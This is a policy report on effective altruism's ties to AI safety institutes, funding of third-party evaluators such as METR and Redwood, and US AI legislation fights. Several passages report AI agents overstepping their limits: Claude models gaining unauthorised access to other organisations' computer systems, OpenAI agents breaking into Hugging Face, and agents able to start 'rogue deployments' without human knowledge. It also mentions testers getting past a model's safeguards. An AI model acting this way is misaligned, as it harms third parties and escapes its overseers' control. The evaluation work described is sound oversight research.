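The executive order gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency with a small budget for the job. In November 2023 NIST announced a US AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models and develop ways to measure their risks.

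On 2 November, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff told the House Science Committee that they planned to give AI safety grants to two outside groups. Another Politico report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, cites a committee spokesperson who said there had been no apparent competition or public notice. NIST then failed to mention the plan at a public session about the institute and at a briefing for congressional staff. In December the committee's leaders sent NIST a letter of concern. The letter didn't identify the groups, but two people familiar with the plan told Politico that one was RAND.

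The committee also cited a RAND report on AI and biological threats as an example of research that had not passed academic peer review. RAND replied that the committee had misrepresented its work, according to an updated version of the article.

A grant awarded without competition would deserve criticism whoever received it, because other research groups would have had no chance to apply. Showing that NIST had been captured would also require knowing why it chose RAND. Officials may have favoured people they knew, or they may have been in a hurry and turned to a large contractor with relevant staff. The second explanation is plausible because the order had imposed deadlines, but NIST could have made its choice easier to defend by announcing the plan.

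The committee had close contact with the network. Matheny testified at its June 2023 hearing on AI (House Science Committee, 2023), and a Horizon fellow was on its staff that October. The committee still challenged a grant to Matheny's organisation in December.

The suspicion also did not turn the letter's signers against the institute. In February 2024 three of them, the Democrats Haley Stevens and Zoe Lofgren and the Republican Jay Obernolte, joined a request for an extra $10 million to set it up, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). The committee later approved a bill to create a permanent centre for evaluating the safety of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. These legislators wanted both fair procedure and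 a safety institute.

### Paul Christiano and the American institute

Paul Christiano, the former adviser to Open Philanthropy, was a much more visible link. At OpenAI he helped develop the now standard method of training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became a separate private organisation, and served with Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

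In March 2024, when he was expected to join the US institute, VentureBeat reported from anonymous sources that some NIST employees were threatening to resign. They feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. His forecasts added to the dispute. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* said he put the odds of AI eradicating humanity at 50-50.

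That description was too simple. In April 2023 Christiano had estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, including through disasters that most people survived. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20%. Those estimates are still extremely high, and critics could reasonably ask whether they would bias him toward alarming conclusions when he judged whether models were dangerous. The Commerce Department appointed him head of AI safety anyway in April 2024, and he left Anthropic's trust to take the job.

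Christiano might have exaggerated risks because he believed in them, or gone easy on Anthropic because of his past role there. The institute's published work gives little support to the second possibility. In November 2024, it and its British counterpart reported on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers used publicly available methods and got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. One unflattering result can't rule out bias elsewhere, but an institute protecting Anthropic would have had an obvious reason to leave it out. As for exaggeration, the report did not predict a catastrophe, and it noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

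In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre became the main government contact for companies that wanted voluntary testing. Lutnick told it to assess foreign models and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. It kept the institute's work on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones.

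The renaming is evidence against strong control by the network, since a new administration could change the institute's purpose with an announcement. It is weaker evidence about the harm done by perceived capture, because Lutnick's stated objection was to regulation, and he acted more than a year before the Defense Department's attack on effective altruism, which was part of the campaign that Forlini described. The administration might well have wanted a different name and remit even if Christiano had never worked there. It also kept the technical testing, which suggests that officials who disliked the word "safety" still saw a use for much of the work.

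By the same standard, the DeepSeek evaluation doesn't prove that the administration has captured the centre. Its conclusion suited a government that wanted American models to win, just as a warning about AI risk would have suited Christiano. In either case, the way to check the conclusion is to repeat the tests.

### Britain's taskforce and the AI Security Institute

Britain started sooner and with public money, announcing £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had just published an essay urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". That autumn, Politico wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "now largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

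The taskforce's advisory board was more varied. It included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had become worried about extinction. The other members included the head of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), a deputy national security adviser, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security and a senior doctor. Most of these others were British government officials with no obvious need for a philanthropist's approval.

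The network was more prominent among the people who did the technical work. The taskforce's early partners included the evaluation team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center and the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy also funded. But the taskforce also worked with Trail of Bits, a computer security company. Early recruits included Yarin Gal from Oxford and David Krueger from Cambridge. Geoffrey Irving later came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung from OpenAI's governance team. Leung had also helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with roots in effective altruism. Few people outside the companies had built or tested the largest models, so experienced staff had to come from the companies or from groups close to them.

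In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The Labour government that replaced the Conservatives in 2024 kept the institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They gave it a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, alongside its work on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

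Raji and other critics of effective altruism had feared that attention to extreme risks would push aside harms such as discrimination, and the institute did drop bias from its priorities. But elected ministers made that decision, citing national security and crime. Holding the network responsible would require evidence that its members persuaded the ministers, or that the institute had planned to study bias until its own staff objected. The emphasis on fraud and child abuse suggests that the government's interests had become at least as important as those of the early advisers.

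The government pays the institute's staff, while philanthropy pays Horizon's fellows. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reported in 2026 that the government had exempted the institute from normal civil service pay limits so that it could compete for experts. Public salaries can't remove the opinions that people bring from earlier jobs, but they do mean that no donor can end someone's post.

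### Was anyone else available?

Defenders of the network say that in 2022 and 2023 governments needed expertise quickly and few other people could supply it. In 1995, Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave legislators technical advice. When Travis Moore was a congressional aide working on a cybersecurity bill, nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he had to ask a large technology company. He later founded TechCongress. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, says that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. It also quotes Cruz, who later wrote the letter about RAND, saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI.

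This explains why busy offices accepted funded staff, and both supporters and critics of the network told Politico the shortage was real. It is less convincing as a claim that no other experts existed. AAAS conceived and launched its AI cohort in about two months, and five of its six fellows had PhDs. TechCongress had already sent nearly 100 people to Congress. Salaries and routes into congressional offices seem to have been scarcer than experts. Open Philanthropy paid for both early, which gave it a say in who arrived first.

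But the AAAS cohort also needed money from AI companies, and some from Horizon. An office that refused a fellow linked to Open Philanthropy might have got one linked to Microsoft, or had nobody to question a company's lobbyists. Raji's preferred experts, who study bias and civil rights, had far less funding. The shortage is therefore a good defence of the offices that took fellows, but it is weaker for donors because they could have supported a wider range of fellows.

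By 2026 the shortage of technical talent had become chronic. In June Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing the most advanced models, and state legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year. Transformer found that congressional offices still relied on company briefings and outside fellows. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation said that technical talent was especially scarce on the right, and his organisation now runs its own fellowship for conservatives. This gives offices another option, but it also comes from a private organisation.

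Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks outside fellowships do some good but asks why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself. Most fellows leave within a year or two and take what they learned with them. Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but fewer than a third could. The old technology office cost $22 million a year when it closed, and Graves estimates a modern equivalent would need close to $100 million. Kosar doubts many politicians will ask for the money, because voters tend to assume Congress already has too many staff.

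## Evaluators funded by people who own Anthropic shares

Congress and the public rely on outsiders to check what AI companies say about their own models. Third-party evaluators do much of this work by testing models or reviewing safety claims. METR studies whether companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Redwood Research tests whether companies' safety methods work, and SaferAI grades companies on how they manage risk. Critics object that such groups depend on money from people who get richer when Anthropic's value rises.

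In September 2026, Kevin Bass made a particularly sweeping version of this charge on X (kevinnbass, 2026). He wrote that Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and now made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He said Good Ventures funds both the groups that warn about AI and the groups that evaluate it. He argued that many of them would fail if Anthropic did, and that they would have more money to spread alarm and shape the regulation they want if it prospered. Bass concluded that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll".

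### Following the money

The $7.7 billion figure is Bass's own, but it is plausible because Dustin Moskovitz joined Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and the company's value has since risen greatly. US foundations must report their investments in public tax returns, so anyone will be able to check the figure against Good Ventures' return for 2026.

If Bass is right, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Good Ventures about $770 million, almost twice what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. Since Moskovitz has promised returns from the shares to philanthropy, the loss would fall mainly on the groups he supports. His promise makes it harder to accuse him of enriching himself, but it strengthens Bass's point that grantees have a stake in the company.

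The next link, from Good Ventures to METR, is much weaker than Bass claimed. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving among its donors, who include:

- the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, which provided METR's first large grant
- foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Astralis
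- individuals from the trading firm Jane Street
- Britain's AI Security Institute
- pooled funds run by Longview and the German organisation Effektiv Spenden
- donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It was once more closely connected to Good Ventures' money. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack investigation, found that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

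Some money from Anthropic's shareholders may still reach METR. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donors are Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, and now Moskovitz. METR's rule covers employees of AI companies, not investors like Tallinn. An Anthropic employee could also give to a pooled fund that later chose to support METR. METR doesn't say how much each donor gives, so outsiders can't tell whether these routes supply a large part of its budget.

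The rule used to be looser. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in a forum post that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, though it excluded senior decision-makers and kept such donations below half of its funding. She also said that METR had to compete with the companies for staff and that fundraising limited its hiring. METR has therefore given up a source of money it could have used, just as that source was about to become much larger.

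The charge fits Redwood better, because Coefficient Giving has given it about $36 million. Redwood's finances also show how much one grant can matter to a small group. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may only reflect the year in which Redwood recorded a large grant. The $36 million would cover more than 12 years of spending at the 2024 rate.

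As TNW pointed out, OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Good Ventures' shares in Anthropic gave Redwood no reason to be lenient, since a harsh report on OpenAI could have helped Anthropic, its main rival. Checking for bias therefore means looking for undue severity toward Anthropic's competitors as well as leniency toward Anthropic.

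Among these evaluators, SaferAI has the most direct link to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies Tallinn as its primary funder and says he attends Anthropic's board meetings as an observer. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on technical projects, including the method behind its ratings. SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

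### The share listing and the donations to come

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called the largest initial public offering in history. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17. At that price the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026).

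Anthropic's listing made thousands of employees millionaires, although many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The company's seven co-founders had pledged in January to give away 80% of their wealth, without naming recipients. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion, before the listing raised the company's value.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told the news site Semafor that he expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. TNW, which reported his remarks, noted that this was a modelled projection that assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Anthropic was the first of the leading AI developers to list.

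The $40 billion would go to every kind of cause. But if only 5% of it went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than the 13 funders on Manifund's list were together expected to give in 2026. Donors with AI shares could then give more to AI safety than all other donors combined, even if most of these shareholders gave nearly everything to hospitals and universities.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who left effective altruism and became one of its fiercest critics, expected Anthropic's IPO to send billions of dollars to the movement. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) called Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, now denies any link to the movement, according to eNCA. For evaluators, the label matters less than where Anthropic employees' donations go. Those donors could reject effective altruism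 and still lose money if an evaluator reported that Anthropic's models were unsafe.

### Money, permission and friendship

An evaluator can depend on a donor's money, on a company's permission to test its models, and on colleagues and friends who work at the company. These dependencies affect findings in different ways, though critics often treat them as one problem.

Money mostly affects which questions evaluators ask. Even if a donor never demands a favourable result, an evaluator who needs a grant renewed may measure how well a model writes computer viruses and avoid asking whether the company should stop training it. In May 2026, the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million. Jacobin adds that several kinds of safety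 research have made AI models perform better without making them safe. If so, a donor with AI shares can profit from that research, but would lose money if research persuaded governments to halt development.

Permission can affect what evaluators publish, and the best evidence of this comes from METR. In February and March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to a wide range of confidential information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made these very hard to stop.

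The companies couldn't veto that report, but METR let them withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of confidential information. It also accepted some cuts without mentioning them, because it thought they didn't affect its conclusions. METR said it needed good working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". One reader commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

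So the need for access changed what METR published, though METR stands by its conclusions. METR would have had the same problem if Pew had provided all of its funding.

Keeping a distance from companies has drawbacks too. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. METR's request helped to uncover an incident before METR had published anything about it.

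Friendship is harder to trace because it leaves few records. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith, who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, followed in November to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled with pride his team's research on how soon powerful AI might arrive, including a report by Ajeya Cotra, who is now on METR's technical staff.

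People in a small specialist field often change jobs this way, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. But an evaluator may accept an assurance from a former colleague that they would question from a stranger, or the two may share an assumption that neither thinks to test. Refusing donations would not prevent this, and replacing everyone who knows people at AI companies would remove many of those who understand the models best.

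### What the evaluators have published

METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public. In May, it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR then published an updated review covering changes Anthropic was expected to make.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a sharper criticism, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They weren't confident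 that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR published two more assessments on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The terms of these projects differed greatly.

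| METR's assessment | What METR could see | What the companies could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal AI agents at four companies, February to March | Internal models and confidential information | Withdraw silently, remove confidential information | All four stayed, with some unmarked cuts |
| Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the review or cut any part | No cuts; METR made minor changes after comments |
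| Anthropic's section on automated research, November | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Remove confidential information, though METR could say so | METR described all the cuts that mattered |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive confidential data | Remove confidential information, though METR could say so | Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative |

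Anthropic had less formal power over METR's work in November than in October, but Anthropic removed far more in November. METR had seen much more by then, so there was more to remove. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers, which is believable, and METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, and METR acknowledged that much of that evidence could be read in several ways.

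If METR worked for Anthropic, it would be unlikely to call the company's risk report far from adequate. However, METR mostly agreed with Anthropic that the current models did not pose a high risk of catastrophe, which is the question that matters most to its business. They may have agreed because the risk really was low, but Anthropic can also tolerate criticism of its reporting more easily than a finding that it should withdraw a model.

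If a company had vetoed a review or quietly withdrawn from a project, outsiders might never have heard about it, so the published cases may be more favorable to the companies than the full set. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies in its spring report. That probably made the companies more willing to take part, but readers can't use the report to check whether METR judged Anthropic more gently than OpenAI.

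SaferAI does compare companies, scoring twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from aviation and nuclear safety. It has downgraded Anthropic three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, but Anthropic still consistently ranks first. A funder who wanted to protect Anthropic might not mind the lower scores, because a customer choosing between AI companies would care more about the ranking. But Anthropic may equally have earned first place. Since SaferAI publishes its method, a group with no money from AI investors could score the same companies again and see whether the order changed.

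That would be a better test than counting criticisms. Researchers could also find an evaluator that had advised Anthropic against a launch and see what happened to its grants afterwards. Or they could compare, over several years, the budgets of groups that call for binding limits on AI companies with those of groups that only help companies carry out voluntary policies.

None of these tests would satisfy Bass, because his theory fits any result. If METR reassures the public, he can say it is protecting Anthropic's shares, and if it raises an alarm, he can say it is creating demand for regulation and for its own services. The narrower claim that SaferAI and Redwood have large funders with a financial interest in Anthropic can be tested and is well supported, but we can't tell from it whether any particular finding is wrong.

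### Connor Williams's case against the movement

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Connor Williams applied the complaint to effective altruism as a whole. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), he argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to restrain them and too willing to let AI systems inherit the future. He wants humanists to take the lead instead.

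He objects to both the movement's interests and its values. Moskovitz could answer the first objection by selling his shares, but the second would remain, because someone with no investments might still think it acceptable for AI systems to replace humanity. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made a related argument in the same magazine, *AI Frontiers*, warning that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total happiness, might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs.

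Hendrycks is also a partial counterexample to Williams. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that his organisation received nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. He still attacked AI companies and the philosophy that many effective altruists share. It's less clear whether a newcomer with the same opinions could have raised that money.

Defenders can also reply that the movement has no common position to capture, because its members disagree sharply about Anthropic. Some campaigners for strict limits have their own money. The Future of Life Institute had $665 million by Nirit Weiss-Blatt's count, so opposition to the companies doesn't depend entirely on donors who own their shares.

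A more traditional defence is that closeness gives safety advocates influence, as Open Philanthropy hoped its OpenAI grant would. The fourth security incident at Anthropic is better evidence for this than the disputed grant, since contact with METR led directly to its discovery. But finding incidents is different from stopping a company, which Williams thinks the movement can no longer do. Nothing METR has published in 2026 refutes him, and METR's stated aim is to provide evidence, not to halt the industry.

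The complaint can also affect a coalition, since Williams wants people to resist the AI companies but not under effective altruists' leadership. Cooperation is still possible, because a humanist campaign could cite METR's findings without accepting anyone's philosophy. We also can't tell from one writer's essay whether churches, unions or other organisations have stayed away for the same reason.

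### Safeguards from auditing and drug trials

Other industries have long relied on evaluators with conflicts of interest. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, and drug makers pay for most trials of their own drugs. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes these arrangements as a model. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, thinks evaluators should receive fair pay under a clear policy on conflicts. METR refuses such pay from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

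Auditing shows why payment needs strict rules. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from the energy company Enron for consulting than for auditing, and Enron's hidden debts soon brought down both firms. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, so that executives couldn't choose their own. Apollo's approach would be safer with a similar rule.

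Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, and some AI safety groups disclose more than others. Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date and amount, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR names its donors but not the amounts they gave. If METR and SaferAI published the same details as Epoch, and said which of their large donors held shares in the companies the two groups assess, readers could judge much of the charge for themselves, though disclosure alone would not make a group less dependent on its donors.

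Recusal, where someone with a conflict takes no part in a decision, works better for personal ties. Apart Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, gives managers 48 hours to report a romantic relationship with someone they supervise. It also requires disclosure or recusal when a relationship affects grantmaking. An evaluator could similarly exclude former Anthropic employees, and people married to them, from assessments of Anthropic.

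A donor can't easily recuse itself from its own investments. US auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, and the nearest equivalent for Good Ventures would be to sell its Anthropic stake. The listing makes selling much easier by creating a public market for the shares. Good Ventures would give up any later gains, which would have gone to charity, but its grantees' budgets would no longer depend on Anthropic's success.

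Pooled funding separates the people who give money from the people who choose evaluators, but it offers little protection if most contributors own the same shares. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Anthropic's employees would all lose money if the company collapsed. Public money isn't always separate either, since Open Philanthropy was a partner in the US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million programme on AI safety. A compulsory fee on all large AI companies would be more robust if somebody other than the companies decided how to spend it. The 2002 law paid for a new board to oversee auditors this way.

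AI evaluators could make silent withdrawals visible by borrowing a practice from drug trials. American law requires sponsors to register most trials publicly near the start and to post the results later, which makes failures harder to hide. AI evaluators could likewise announce each assessment when it begins and name the company. After a veto, the public could then see that the results were missing. METR could adopt this rule without new money or a new law, although some companies might refuse to take part.

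Most evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and only a legal right of access would change that. Listed companies, by contrast, must be audited every year even if they dislike the auditor's questions. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose AI models and appoint outside experts to evaluate them. METR already gives technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office. Experts appointed this way would still know people at the companies, but they wouldn't need the companies' goodwill to keep working.

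## Three fights over AI laws: SB 1047, the federal moratorium and SB 53

Evaluators can get a legal right to inspect AI models only if legislators vote for it, and the AI safety community is too small to supply many votes. Three fights in 2024 and 2025 tested whether allies could provide the missing support. California's governor vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, although famous scientists, actors and the actors' union supported it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, and that September California enacted a milder bill, SB 53.

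### SB 1047 and its sponsors

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to prevent disasters caused by the largest AI models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions of them that cost more than $10 million to adapt. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, pay for yearly outside audits and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. They would also have had to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). If a violation caused or threatened serious harm, the state could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

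In California, outside groups can "sponsor" a bill, meaning they help draft it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, which later issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of Dan Hendrycks's organisation, an Open Philanthropy grantee. The other two had different origins. Sneha Revanur started Encode Justice as a teenager to oppose the use of algorithms in bail decisions, and Economic Security California Action campaigned for guaranteed incomes and against corporate power.

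Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed the bill, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported. Wiener also made concessions to the industry. He replaced a planned agency with a nine-member board that the governor and legislature would appoint, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and put the state's lead at risk (CalChamber, 2024).

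Opponents attacked the sponsors' ties. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, and critics pointed out that it could profit from the audits his group wanted to make compulsory. He gave up his shares in July 2024. Some venture capitalists and their allies also described the bill as an effective altruist project. Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat who had questioned NIST's plan for AI safety grants, objected instead that the bill concentrated on hypothetical extreme risks and neglected present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Changing the sponsors or their donors would not have answered her objection.

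None of the large companies dropped its opposition after Hendrycks gave up his shares, which is some evidence that they had reasons other than his conflict of interest. Despite the attacks, both chambers of the legislature passed the final version by wide margins in August.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He had three main objections:

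- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous.
- It ignored how people used a model, and applied the same strict standards to basic functions as to decisions in high-risk settings.
- It was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

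Newsom also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024).

Newsom mentioned neither effective altruism nor the sponsors, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't matter to him, because a governor has little reason to admit such a motive. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing-power threshold as SB 1047 and applies most of its duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. So his complaint about targeting the largest models can't have been decisive by itself. In the month of the veto, he had also said publicly that he feared a chilling effect on open-source AI, which fits the pressure on him from companies and from Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

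More than 120 actors, directors and other entertainment figures, along with SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and broadcasters, asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, but only in September, after the legislature had passed it. On 17 September, with the union's support, he signed two other bills that restrict the use of AI copies of performers. Those bills dealt with the union's most direct interest, so vetoing SB 1047 twelve days later lost him less support among actors than it would have if SB 1047 had been the only bill they wanted.

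The same was true of other possible allies. Newsom wrote that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. Few of SB 1047's supporters outside the AI safety community would have called it their top priority. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, said in the group's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had forfeited the country's best chance to regulate AI. Polls commissioned by the sponsors had found large majorities in favour, but people who tell a pollster that they support a bill may never base their vote on it.

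### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban, or "moratorium", on state regulation of AI to President Trump's main budget bill. It would have stopped states from passing or enforcing laws that restricted AI, but allowed laws that "facilitate" it. It set no federal rules to replace the blocked state laws. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports a Stanford count that 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016.

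The ban was worded so broadly that it could have covered almost any computational tool, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The House exempted criminal laws, but Senator Ted Cruz left that exemption out of the Senate version, which might therefore have blocked a Utah law against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

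Cruz put the ban in the budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. Every provision in a budget bill has to concern the budget, so Cruz tied the ban to $500 million in new money for broadband and AI infrastructure. But Alvarez warned that states could also have lost access to the existing $42.5 billion broadband programme.

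Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the ban. So did David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Supporters argued that 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies down and help China.

The opposition to the federal moratorium was far broader than the coalition behind SB 1047. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. The Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also objected. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) also lists child-safety groups and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

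Many of these opponents were defending existing state laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that her first thought was that Texas had just passed a law to protect children from AI. The ban would have undone that law, and the Texas legislature would not meet again for nearly two years. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of musicians' voices, which gave artists a stake in the outcome and U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a reason to listen to them.

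### Five days in the Senate

By the last weekend of June, Republican governors and state legislators were campaigning openly against the ban. On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and the use of creators' likenesses. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, she hoped the deal would also help her own bill on children's online safety.

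That night the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group that grew out of effective altruism, published an analysis of the new text, concluding that the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. On Monday several advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders. The same day Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative activist, reportedly began calling Blackburn's office. Davis had gone on Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators, and he later said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. He said he also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral.

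Blackburn abandoned the deal late Monday, saying it could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed removing the ban altogether. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quotes Cantwell as saying the compromise did nothing for children or consumers and gave technology companies a new shield against lawsuits. Early Tuesday, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against, reportedly because he opposed every amendment on principle.

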